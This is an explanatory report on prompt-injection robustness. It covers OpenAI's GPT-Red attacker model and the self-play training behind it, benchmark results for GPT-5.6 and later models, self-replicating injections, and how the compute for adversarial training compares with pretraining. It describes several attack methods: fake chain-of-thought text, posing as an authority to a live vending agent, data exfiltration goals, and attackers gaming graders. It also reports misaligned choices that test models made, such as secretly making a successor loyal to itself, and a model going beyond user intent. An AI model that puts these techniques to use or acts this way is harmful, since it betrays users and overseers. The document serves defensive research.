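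A shared test removes some of these differences and allows a much fairer comparison than the companies' own tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 20.0% for the strongest version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red, and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. But the benchmark covers only one set of attacks, and it can't rank the finished products because their safeguards differ. The figures are also becoming outdated, since Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic has released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

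### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In its Atlas post, OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering on the web. An agent may encounter hostile text almost anywhere, and attackers will keep adapting. The company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case.

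The best recent results may seem to contradict this. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, because

$$(1-0.023)^{129} \approx 0.05$$

An agent that failed 2.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on the test. Attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and will look for whatever the test left out. Dziemian (2026) describes a public contest in which people found successful attacks on all 13 models they tried.

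All this means that developers can't yet rely on training alone to keep an agent safe, especially where one mistake would do serious harm, though it doesn't prove that a complete solution is impossible. The programmer Simon Willison accepts on his blog (2026) that training appears to make injections much harder, but he still advises against systems in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. OpenAI similarly advises its users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check what it is about to do before confirming a purchase or an email, and give it narrow instructions.

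## GPT-Red: attack generation at the scale of a production training run

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections that work on its other models. It continues the approach OpenAI took with Atlas but covers many more kinds of task. Training it took about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent production model. OpenAI published the method in July 2026, shortly after releasing GPT-5.6, the first production model trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red.

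OpenAI's post announcing GPT-Red explains that OpenAI first trained the attacker by self-play against a population of other models. GPT-Red wrote attacks for training GPT-5.6 only after its own training had ended, so its weights never adapted to GPT-5.6. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes GPT-Red as a sparring partner for OpenAI's other models, which could wrongly suggest that it and GPT-5.6 trained together.

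### What GPT-Red can change and see

In each task, Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red edit a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. If an agent is searching the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the agent is making slides, GPT-Red can alter a market report the agent downloaded. It can't edit privileged files, such as the AGENTS.md file where a user leaves standing instructions for a coding agent. The attack goals include getting the agent to send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

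GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it may edit. It can also test attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes receives the defender's full record of reasoning and actions, often with the probability the defender assigned to each token. The researchers call this black-box access because GPT-Red never receives the defender's weights, though, like the Atlas attacker, it gets more information than an outsider would.

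In another respect, the threat model is narrower than real life. A real attacker could spread an attack across several web pages they control, or across an email and a shared file. GPT-Red can attack through only one place, so defenders aren't trained against attacks spread across several.

### Searching with the defender in the loop

GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal for writing files and running code. The other works much like the Atlas simulator. It runs the defender on a draft attack and returns the result, but it also returns comments from judge models.

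Because GPT-Red can write code, it can search systematically. In one published run, it wrote a script that sent five variants of an attack to the defender five times each and counted the answers. Four variants worked every time and the fifth worked once. In another run, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range. If each answer halves the range, 14 answers are enough to identify one PIN among 10,000.

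Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of refinement helps by giving a frozen attacker the same number of queries to use either for independent attempts or for sequential ones, where it saw each result before writing the next attempt. The attacker succeeded at least once on a larger share of tasks when it worked in sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

### The self-play loop

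Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three suppliers' quotes, stored as files, and recommend one. One round of training on this task would have seven steps:

1. The training system chooses the task, with its conversation and files, and a defender from the population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, here one of the three quotes, and what the attack should achieve, such as getting the agent to upload all the quotes to an outside address. It also shows GPT-Red the user's request.
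3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system puts the attack into the chosen quote and lets the defender carry on from that point.
6. Graders check whether the agent uploaded the quotes and whether it completed the comparison.
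7. RL updates both the attacker and the defender.

Wallace and colleagues describe the rewards in words and don't name the RL algorithm. In its simplest form, the reward rule for a task like this would be

$$r_A = v\,s, \qquad r_D = (1-s)\,c$$

where *r*ₐ is the attacker's reward and *r*_D the defender's. Each of the other letters is 1 or 0: *v* is 1 if the attack is valid, *s* if it achieves its goal, and *c* if the defender completes the user's task. An agent that ignores the injection but botches the comparison earns nothing, and neither does the attacker. GPT-Red therefore can't win just by confusing the agent, which was AdvGame's objection to zero-sum rewards.

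### What the validity checks catch

An attacker model trained with RL will use any route to a reward, including ones unavailable to real attackers. For example, someone who owns a web page can change its text, but not the format in which a search tool returns it. The training system therefore fixes where the attack is placed, and programs and judge models check properties such as its length and format. Wallace and colleagues report that these checks were highly effective in a qualitative assessment, but they give no error rate.

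The direct-injection tasks were easier to exploit. They extend IH-Challenge, which uses small Python graders, and often have symmetric rewards, so the attacker wins whenever the defender breaks a higher-ranked rule for any reason. Some attackers learned to ask for a reply in a script that the grader misclassified as forbidden symbols. Others asked for output nested so deeply that the defender was likely to mismatch its brackets.

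Neither trick persuades the defender to obey the wrong person. Guo and colleagues had tried to exclude such wins from IH-Challenge by keeping the tasks easy under attack, but Wallace and colleagues report that prompts exploiting ambiguous rules remained common. A defender that trains on these prompts may partly be learning how the graders interpret those rules. This also affects the test results, because one of the benchmarks for GPT-5.6 consists of attacks of this kind.

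### Turning ordinary tasks into adversarial ones

OpenAI built most of its training scenarios from tasks it already used to teach models to browse, code or handle email. It paused each task at a point where the agent was about to read outside text, and GPT-Red edited that text. This trains the defender on the kind of work it will do in use, and OpenAI can turn each new set of ordinary tasks into adversarial ones.

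The indirect injection tasks covered web browsing, services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, developer-supplied functions, and coding. In some tasks, GPT-Red had an image generator and had to submit an image, such as an advertisement in a screenshot or a scanned document. If this replaced an image the agent needed, the new image had to preserve the facts required to answer the user.

The team also built jailbreak tasks, in which the attacker steers a conversation to get help that the defender should refuse. A judge compares the reply with the most harmful answer possible, and the closer the match, the higher the attacker's reward. Two filters keep the attacker from earning reward too easily. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply. The other rejects attacks that don't look like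 something a user might plausibly write.

### Frozen and trained attackers

The controlled experiments were much smaller than the final run. They used IH-Challenge tasks, an attacker without refusal training, and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model given only a prompt, a frozen model given a prompt and the query tool, and a model that learned through self-play. On direct injections held back from training, the defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

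So a trained attacker was more useful than an untrained one, even when the untrained one could revise its attacks. But as in AdvGame's ablation, neither frozen attacker had learned to attack beforehand. The experiment didn't test an attacker that had been trained through self-play and then frozen, which is the kind that generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training. It therefore supports the method that produced GPT-Red more directly than it supports OpenAI's later use of GPT-Red.

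Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers alone against a fixed defender. These attackers became good at beating that defender but did worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on one strategy. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

A well-known failure of self-play is cycling, in which the attacker finds a trick, the defender learns to resist it, the attacker moves on, and the defender forgets how to resist the old trick. To check whether the attacker was forgetting old tricks, the researchers saved copies of both models throughout training and tested attackers against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved defender, so the attacker seems to have gained new skills without losing old ones.

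The attacker's success rate still rose and fell during training. It fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks only later.

One of those later types is the fake chain of thought, in which the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, compared it in MIT Technology Review to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it. OpenAI presents the attack as something its attackers discovered, though the researchers acknowledge that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) independently described the same kind of attack.

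### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

When Wallace and colleagues ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers had in several of the academic systems. Adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, made this strategy less effective.

Suppose one trick works on six of nine defenders, and another works on the remaining three. An attacker that always uses the first trick succeeds two-thirds of the time. If it uses its queries to find out which trick works on the defender it is facing, it can succeed every time. An attacker trained against a single defender on which the first trick works would already succeed every time, so it would gain nothing by learning the second.

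The researchers tested this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models, then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to its target. The researchers publish no matching figures for an attacker trained against one model, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety the extra defenders added. They judged the variety of the finished GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, without a measure like Tava's diversity retention.

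For the final run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it on all the task types against a set of past OpenAI models, including the most robust ones. The team mixed in ordinary RL tasks so that GPT-Red would stay honest and keep its ability to follow instructions and work interactively in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After training, GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

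### GPT-Red against people and live agents

In OpenAI's best-known result for GPT-Red, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI ran the test on its own copy of the public contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

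Part of that gap comes from the query tool. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better with the tool. Training also helped, since GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries. GPT-Red also tended to use more queries. The researchers caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, because a person may come up with a scenario or class of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

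OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that Andon Labs had built. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red was given a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, then attacked the real system by posing as someone with authority over it. It met all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says that new safeguards are being tested. The test covered only one agent, but it shows that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a working system.

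In a third test, GPT-Red had to get a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. It could choose the order of the scenarios and apply what it learned from one to the next. The researchers ran the test three times with GPT-Red and three times with GPT-5.5. Both models did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

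### GPT-5.6's results

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the RL stage of GPT-5.6 alongside its ordinary training tasks and held back three kinds of material for testing. It ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search or function calling, and the whole domain of agentic coding. Excluding agentic coding provided a good test of generalisation, but it also left out a major use of the model, since OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 in Codex.

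On this held-out material, GPT-5.6's robustness rose above 50% in every case and reached 89% in the best. By training on weaker attacks, it had learned to resist some stronger ones, but in the worst case nearly half still succeeded. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, which the researchers say can keep any model from a perfect score.

The table converts the main results into attack success rates.

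| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
| Copy of the indirect contest | GPT-Red, with the query tool | Under 4% of attempts |
| Stored attacks from the indirect contest | People | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| Stored fake chain-of-thought attacks | A specialised attacker | 4.1% (94.8% for GPT-5.1) |
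| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50% |

The 84% and the under-4% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. If GPT-Red made 50 attempts in each of 100 scenarios and 3.77% of the attempts succeeded, the roughly 188 successes could all come from four scenarios or be spread across all 100. OpenAI doesn't report the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually beats GPT-5.6, which a user facing a persistent attacker would want to know.

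A success rate averaged over all attempts also includes the attacker's early drafts, many of which probably had little chance of working. This may help explain why GPT-Red's direct injections succeed only 0.05% of the time, while the stored fake chain-of-thought attacks succeed about 80 times as often.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports how often indirect attacks succeeded against each of the three GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% of the time for Sol, the flagship, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra, and 2.94% for Luna, the fastest. The more capable models were slightly easier to attack, which would fit Google's observation that better instruction-following can make a model more vulnerable, but the differences are small. TechRepublic also notes that these are rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

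### How much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red?

Neither the paper nor its appendices report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, though comparing versions trained with and without them would be the obvious experiment. The appendices contain more examples of attacks and descriptions of the benchmarks, and their side-by-side examples compare GPT-5.6 with older models.

Those older models differ from GPT-5.6 in much more than their adversarial training. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Most of the older models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the post. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from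 four months earlier, but that model had already received some of the same kind of training. The comparison may therefore understate the whole programme's effect, and may also attribute to GPT-Red the effects of other changes between the models.

The comparison with GPT-5.1 avoids the precursors but has a different problem. Most of the stored attacks came from attackers that had trained against earlier models, so the collection favours attacks that worked on those models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each falls for a different random 10% of attacks. If a developer keeps only the attacks that beat the older model, the older one will seem to resist none and the newer one will seem to resist 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about a set of stored jailbreaks, saying that lower scores for earlier models were to be expected because attackers wrote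 the prompts to beat them.

Two results are stronger evidence that GPT-Red's attacks made the models more robust. In the copy of the contest, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for each model, so selection can't account for the steady fall in its success rate from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also became more robust to the held-out attacks during its own training, which rules out differences in pretraining as the cause. The same training run taught it many other things, but they seem unlikely to have produced so large a gain against such specific attacks. Together with the controlled experiments, these results make it probable that GPT-Red's attacks helped a good deal, though the size of the effect is unknown.

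GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests, so a model could learn to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks and still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses different ones. None of the stored human attacks worked on GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against this, but people wrote them before the model existed and couldn't adapt them to it. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks through queries, though its weights stayed fixed.

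The hardened GPT-5-Mini became easier to beat once Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against it. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against GPT-5.6. Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to do this because OpenAI keeps it internal so that its skills don't reach real attackers. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves OpenAI as the only source for nearly all of these measurements.

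OpenAI also says that the training left the model's normal capabilities unaffected, and that it checked for over-refusal with specially designed tasks. It reports no scores for capabilities or over-refusal in the post or the paper. Those scores would be useful because in the academic systems, robustness usually came with more refusals or worse instruction-following.

### Conversations, images and harmful requests

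GPT-Red had less training on image tasks, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek harmful content. Wallace and colleagues list all three as future work.

Tests of later GPT-5.6 models fit this pattern. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and tested them with multi-turn jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies. According to the update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the new models did about as well as their recent predecessors, so the tests did not show the large gains seen on prompt injection. OpenAI ran these tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings and calls the jailbreak results directional rather than definitive. The results are weak evidence about the July versions, which OpenAI tested at high reasoning levels for the GPT-Red paper.

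The gains may also be uneven across types of prompt injection. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that the July version of Sol scored 91.0% on an older test of injections in function calls, compared with 100% on a test of injections through connected services. OpenAI has since retired both tests because it says recent models have saturated them, although a score of 91% leaves room for improvement.

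### Injections that copy themselves

GPT-Red can also search for a new kind of attack if the developers give it a new goal. In June 2026, OpenAI used GPT-Red-style attackers to search for injections that would make an agent carry out a harmful task and repeat the injection in its own output. If another agent read that output, the attack could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. OpenAI published the results on September 25 in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist".

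Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports successful cases involving email, files and Slack messages. All of them took place in simulation, and each showed a single agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The cases show that the necessary step is possible, but not that an outbreak would sustain itself. For an attack to keep spreading, each compromised agent would have to pass it on successfully to at least one other agent on average:

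$$R = n\,p \ge 1$$

Here *n* is the number of other agents that read the infected output, and *p* is the chance that each of them both obeys the injection and copies it. If an agent's emails reach 20 other agents, *p* would therefore have to be below 5% to stop the spread. This model is simplified, but it shows why a failure rate that looks low for one agent could still be too high for a network.

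Some of these attacks came from models other than the finished GPT-Red. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, a smaller attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, which worked on a defender based on the same model. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, found the Slack attack, whose target was also GPT-5.5. OpenAI has now added self-copying to the goals it gives its attackers, and it expects future models to resist such injections better because their training will have included them.

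### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued adversarial training for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, released in September 2026. Robustness to the indirect attacks OpenAI had used to test GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Robustness to direct injections reached 99.99%.

OpenAI also reports progress on jailbreaks, where GPT-Red's coverage had been weaker. Astra did better than earlier models in two tests. The first used stored jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In the second, adaptive attackers could probe the model over several turns, and the model succeeded only if it withstood every attempt within the attacker's budget. These attackers had not been used in training either, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those that had. The results are better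 evidence of generalisation than a test against a familiar attacker would be, although OpenAI built the new attackers too.

In an external test of prompt injection, Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks collected in its public contests, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security gave 20.0% for GPT-5.6, also with 15 attempts, so that figure must come from a different version of the benchmark or different settings.

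Astra improved about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks, compared with eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test. The version Gray Swan tested also had safeguards enabled, which may have contributed to its lead. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one test counts individual attempts and the other counts scenarios with up to 15 attempts. But one would also expect a larger gain on the internal test if Astra had become especially good at resisting the kind of attacker it trained against.

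## How much data and compute the training takes compared with pretraining

Academic adversarial training uses a tiny fraction of the data and compute that pretraining does. Self-RedTeam trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three hours on four GPUs, using roughly one token for every 150,000 tokens of pretraining, and cut the success rate of adversarial WildJailbreak prompts against it from 86% to 49%. GPT-Red's training took far more compute, though OpenAI hasn't published how much.

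### Prompts, rollouts, tokens and operations

Papers often describe the size of a training run by its number of seed prompts. This number is a poor measure of compute, because one seed can lead to many rollouts. For example, AdvGRPO normally samples eight attacks for each goal, and the defender has to answer them all. Rollouts also vary in length. A chatbot can refuse a request in 50 tokens, while a browser agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task.

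The best measure of compute is the number of arithmetic operations. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, use a standard approximation. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations to read or write a token. Training on a token takes about 6*N*, because the model also has to work out how to adjust each weight. A run of adversarial training therefore costs roughly

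$$C \approx 2N D_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J D_{\text{judge}} + 6N D_{\text{train}}$$

where the three *D*s are the numbers of tokens generated, judged and trained on, and *N_J* is the size of the judge. Pretraining has only the last term.

The first term can be by far the largest. If an attacker tries 50 drafts on the defender before submitting one, and each trial is as long as the final rollout, the trials take 100*N* operations per token of the final rollout, compared with 6*N* for training on it. GPT-Red's training system discards such trials, so a count of training examples would leave out most of the compute.

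### Counting Self-RedTeam's training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 26,000 seed prompts for RL and 30,000 supervised examples in the Self-RedTeam paper, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The attacker rewrites only half of the seed prompts, so one pass produces 13,000 attacks and 26,000 replies, or 39,000 outputs.

The real number may be lower. Training stopped after 200 of 300 scheduled steps at a batch size of 128, or 25,600 examples in total. If the batch size counts single outputs rather than whole rounds, the run covered only about two-thirds of the 39,000.

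The paper limits each output to 2,048 tokens but doesn't report the average length. If outputs and supervised examples averaged 1,000 tokens, the run would have used 39 million tokens for RL and 30 million for supervised training, or 69 million in total.

The pretraining figure is uncertain too. Qwen2.5's developers used 18 trillion tokens for the family, but they haven't said how many they used for each model. Howe and colleagues estimate 10.5 trillion for every model above half a billion parameters, based on how data was divided among the previous generation of models. That gives a ratio of about 1 to 150,000. The ratio would be about 1 to 260,000 with 18 trillion tokens, and about 1 to 220,000 with the roughly 15 trillion used for Llama 3.1. Even if every output and example had been 2,048 tokens long, the 10.5 trillion estimate would still give 1 to 74,000.

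The operations take a little more work to count. The model generates the outputs, WildGuard reads them, and the model trains on them. The original model also has to process each output, because the algorithm penalises drift away from it. Qwen2.5-7B and WildGuard both have about 7 billion parameters, so the same *N* serves for both:

| Step | Tokens | Operations per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
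| Generate attacks and replies | 39 million | 2*N* | 0.55 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compare with the original model | 39 million | 2*N* | 0.55 × 10¹⁸ |
| Judge | 39 million | 2*N* | 0.55 × 10¹⁸ |
| Train on the outputs | 39 million | 6*N* | 1.64 × 10¹⁸ |
| Write the supervised answers | 30 million | 2*N* | 0.42 × 10¹⁸ |
| Train on the supervised answers | 30 million | 6*N* | 1.26 × 10¹⁸ |
| All steps | | | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ |

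Pretraining on 10.5 trillion tokens takes about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, so the RL training takes about 1/89,000 as much compute, or 0.001%. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in tokens because several models process each RL token. The estimate leaves out the instructions and prompts that the models read before writing, which would raise the RL total somewhat.

The judge's verdicts contain little information. WildGuard gives three yes-or-no labels per round, so its labels for all 26,000 rounds would fit in a 10-kilobyte file. This is probably enough because the model can already recognise and refuse harmful requests, and RL only has to make refusal more common. In a run of the same size, the abliterated Llama's rate of safe replies to the toxic requests in OR-Bench, another refusal benchmark, rose from 1.4% to 84.6%. This suggests that removing its refusals had left most of the underlying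 ability intact.

### Running times

Liu and colleagues ran each experiment on four H200 GPUs, including the judge. They report these times:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender only | 1 h 33 min | 1 h 51 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 14 min | 2 h 43 min |
| Defender only, supervised data | 2 h 35 min | 3 h 35 min |
| Self-play, supervised data | 2 h 59 min | 3 h 33 min |

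Without supervised data, self-play took 44% longer than defender-only training on Qwen and 47% longer on Llama, roughly as expected from 50% more training samples. With supervised data, the difference shrank to 15% on Qwen and disappeared on Llama. The paper cites the Llama result as evidence of efficiency, but the timings are odd because supervised data added 105 minutes to Llama's defender-only run and only 50 minutes to its self-play run, although the amount of supervised training should have been similar. The runs without supervised data are a better guide to how much time self-play adds.

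The full Qwen run took about 12 GPU-hours. An H200 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usually used for training, so the run can't have exceeded 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a ten-thousandth of pretraining. This limit doesn't depend on any assumption about output length. The estimate in the table implies that the GPUs ran at about 12% of their maximum speed, which is plausible for RL because generating text one token at a time uses GPUs inefficiently.

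For a comparison in GPU-hours, one needs a pretraining run with a known cost. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, which do arithmetic as fast as the H200. At the same efficiency, 10.5 trillion tokens would take about 390,000 hours. The three ratios for Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B are then:

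| Measure | Self-RedTeam | Pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 69 million | 10.5 trillion | 1 to 150,000 |
| Operations | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 1 to 89,000 |
| GPU-hours | 12 | 390,000 | 1 to 32,000 |

All three describe the same training, so anyone quoting a ratio should say which measure it uses. Academic systems also differ a lot in how much compute they use. AdvGame's run took up to 48 hours on 16 H200s, or up to 768 GPU-hours, which is about 64 times Self-RedTeam's total and roughly 1/500 of the pretraining estimate. This larger budget may explain some of AdvGame's lead in robustness over Self-RedTeam.

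### What is known about GPT-Red's compute

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red as the largest published safety RL run. They say its total compute was roughly similar to that of the RL post-training of OpenAI's recent production GPT-5 models, but they don't report the number of operations or tokens, or the ratio to pretraining.

The ratio therefore depends on the size of OpenAI's RL stage, which is unknown. If that stage used 1% as much compute as pretraining, GPT-Red's share would be about 900 times Self-RedTeam's. At 10%, it would be about 9,000 times. Both percentages are illustrative. The gap in absolute compute would be even larger if GPT-5.5's pretraining used more compute than that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, as seems likely.

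Most of what OpenAI disclosed concerns the compute used for GPT-Red, the attacker. It hasn't said how much of GPT-5.6's own RL stage was devoted to training against GPT-Red's attacks. It's also unclear whether the compute figure for GPT-Red includes training the defenders that learned alongside it and running them to answer its queries. The figure does include the ordinary tasks mixed into GPT-Red's training, so not all of the compute was used for learning to attack.

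Training the attacker took a whole RL stage, but OpenAI can use its attacks to train more than one defender. It probably can't keep using the same attacker for long, though. GPT-Red's precursors took increasing amounts of compute over six months, and Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers as the defenders improve. Outsiders can't judge whether the extra compute was justified without a comparison against an attacker trained with less.

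### How costs grow with model size

The best public data on how these requirements grow comes from classifiers, which are much simpler models that only label a text, for example as spam or not spam. Howe and colleagues used two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Their Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, added ten tokens to the text. It succeeded if the model labelled the original text correctly but mislabelled the attacked version.

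Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tests Qwen2.5 chat models at three sizes on harmful requests and also finds that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

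Adversarial training helped far more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and used supervised learning to train the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but more compute in total, because each round required more compute.

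To compare attacks on models of different sizes, the team expressed the attacker's compute as a share of pretraining compute. If an attack makes the model read *t* tokens, and pretraining used *D* tokens, the share is

$$\frac{2Nt}{6ND} = \frac{t}{3D}$$

Every Pythia model was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, so an attack that uses one-millionth as much compute as pretraining runs about 900,000 tokens through the model, whatever its size.

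Before adversarial training, attacks of this strength succeeded against Pythia on the spam task 50% of the time. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute lowered that rate to under 10%. This training used only as much compute as ten of the attacks.

That share is almost the same as Self-RedTeam's, but it represents much less training. For Pythia, 0.001% of pretraining is equivalent to training on 3 million tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, which was pretrained on about 35 times as many tokens, it is equivalent to about 105 million. Pretraining a model for longer therefore lowers the share even if the adversarial training stays the same.

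Finding the attacks probably takes most of the compute used to train a classifier this way. Greedy Coordinate Gradient tests 128 candidate changes in each iteration, and the team raised the number of iterations from 8 to 64 during training. A round that trains on only 1,000 examples therefore needs about 200,000 trial runs of the model to attack 200 examples at the start of training, and 1.6 million by the end.

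### Whether attackers can outspend defenders

Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues model the odds of success as a power of the compute spent:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

Here ρ is the success rate, κ the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. If *a* were 0.5, four times the compute would double the odds of success, so a 2% success rate would become nearly 4%. The formula has no threshold above which a model is safe. A test that uses little compute can therefore make a model look secure when an attacker with more compute could still break it.

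The team also measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie close to straight lines, which means that

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

The slope *s* was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, a defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the compute an attacker needs, and a hundred times as much to offset a tenfold increase in the attacker's compute. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

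Larger models needed less adversarial training, relative to their pretraining, to force an attacker to use a given amount of compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The result also depends on the training method. The team notes that attacks on a model's internal representations, such as those Xhonneux and colleagues used, take less compute to find, so training against them could favour the defender.

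A defender spends compute on training once, and that training protects every copy of the model. These graphs show the attacker's compute for a single input, so a thousand separate successes would take a thousand times as much, unless one attack works repeatedly, as Google's did against Gemini.

### Adding documents to pretraining

Developers can also try to influence a model's behaviour before post-training begins. Tice and colleagues compared four models that differed mainly in their training data about AI. They pretrained the baseline model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained it on 50 billion tokens. Midtraining is a final stage of base training that uses longer and higher-quality documents.

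For one variant, the team added synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act well. These made up about 1% of the data, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Another variant received the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly. For the last variant, the team removed text about AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

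Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Training data | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
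|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

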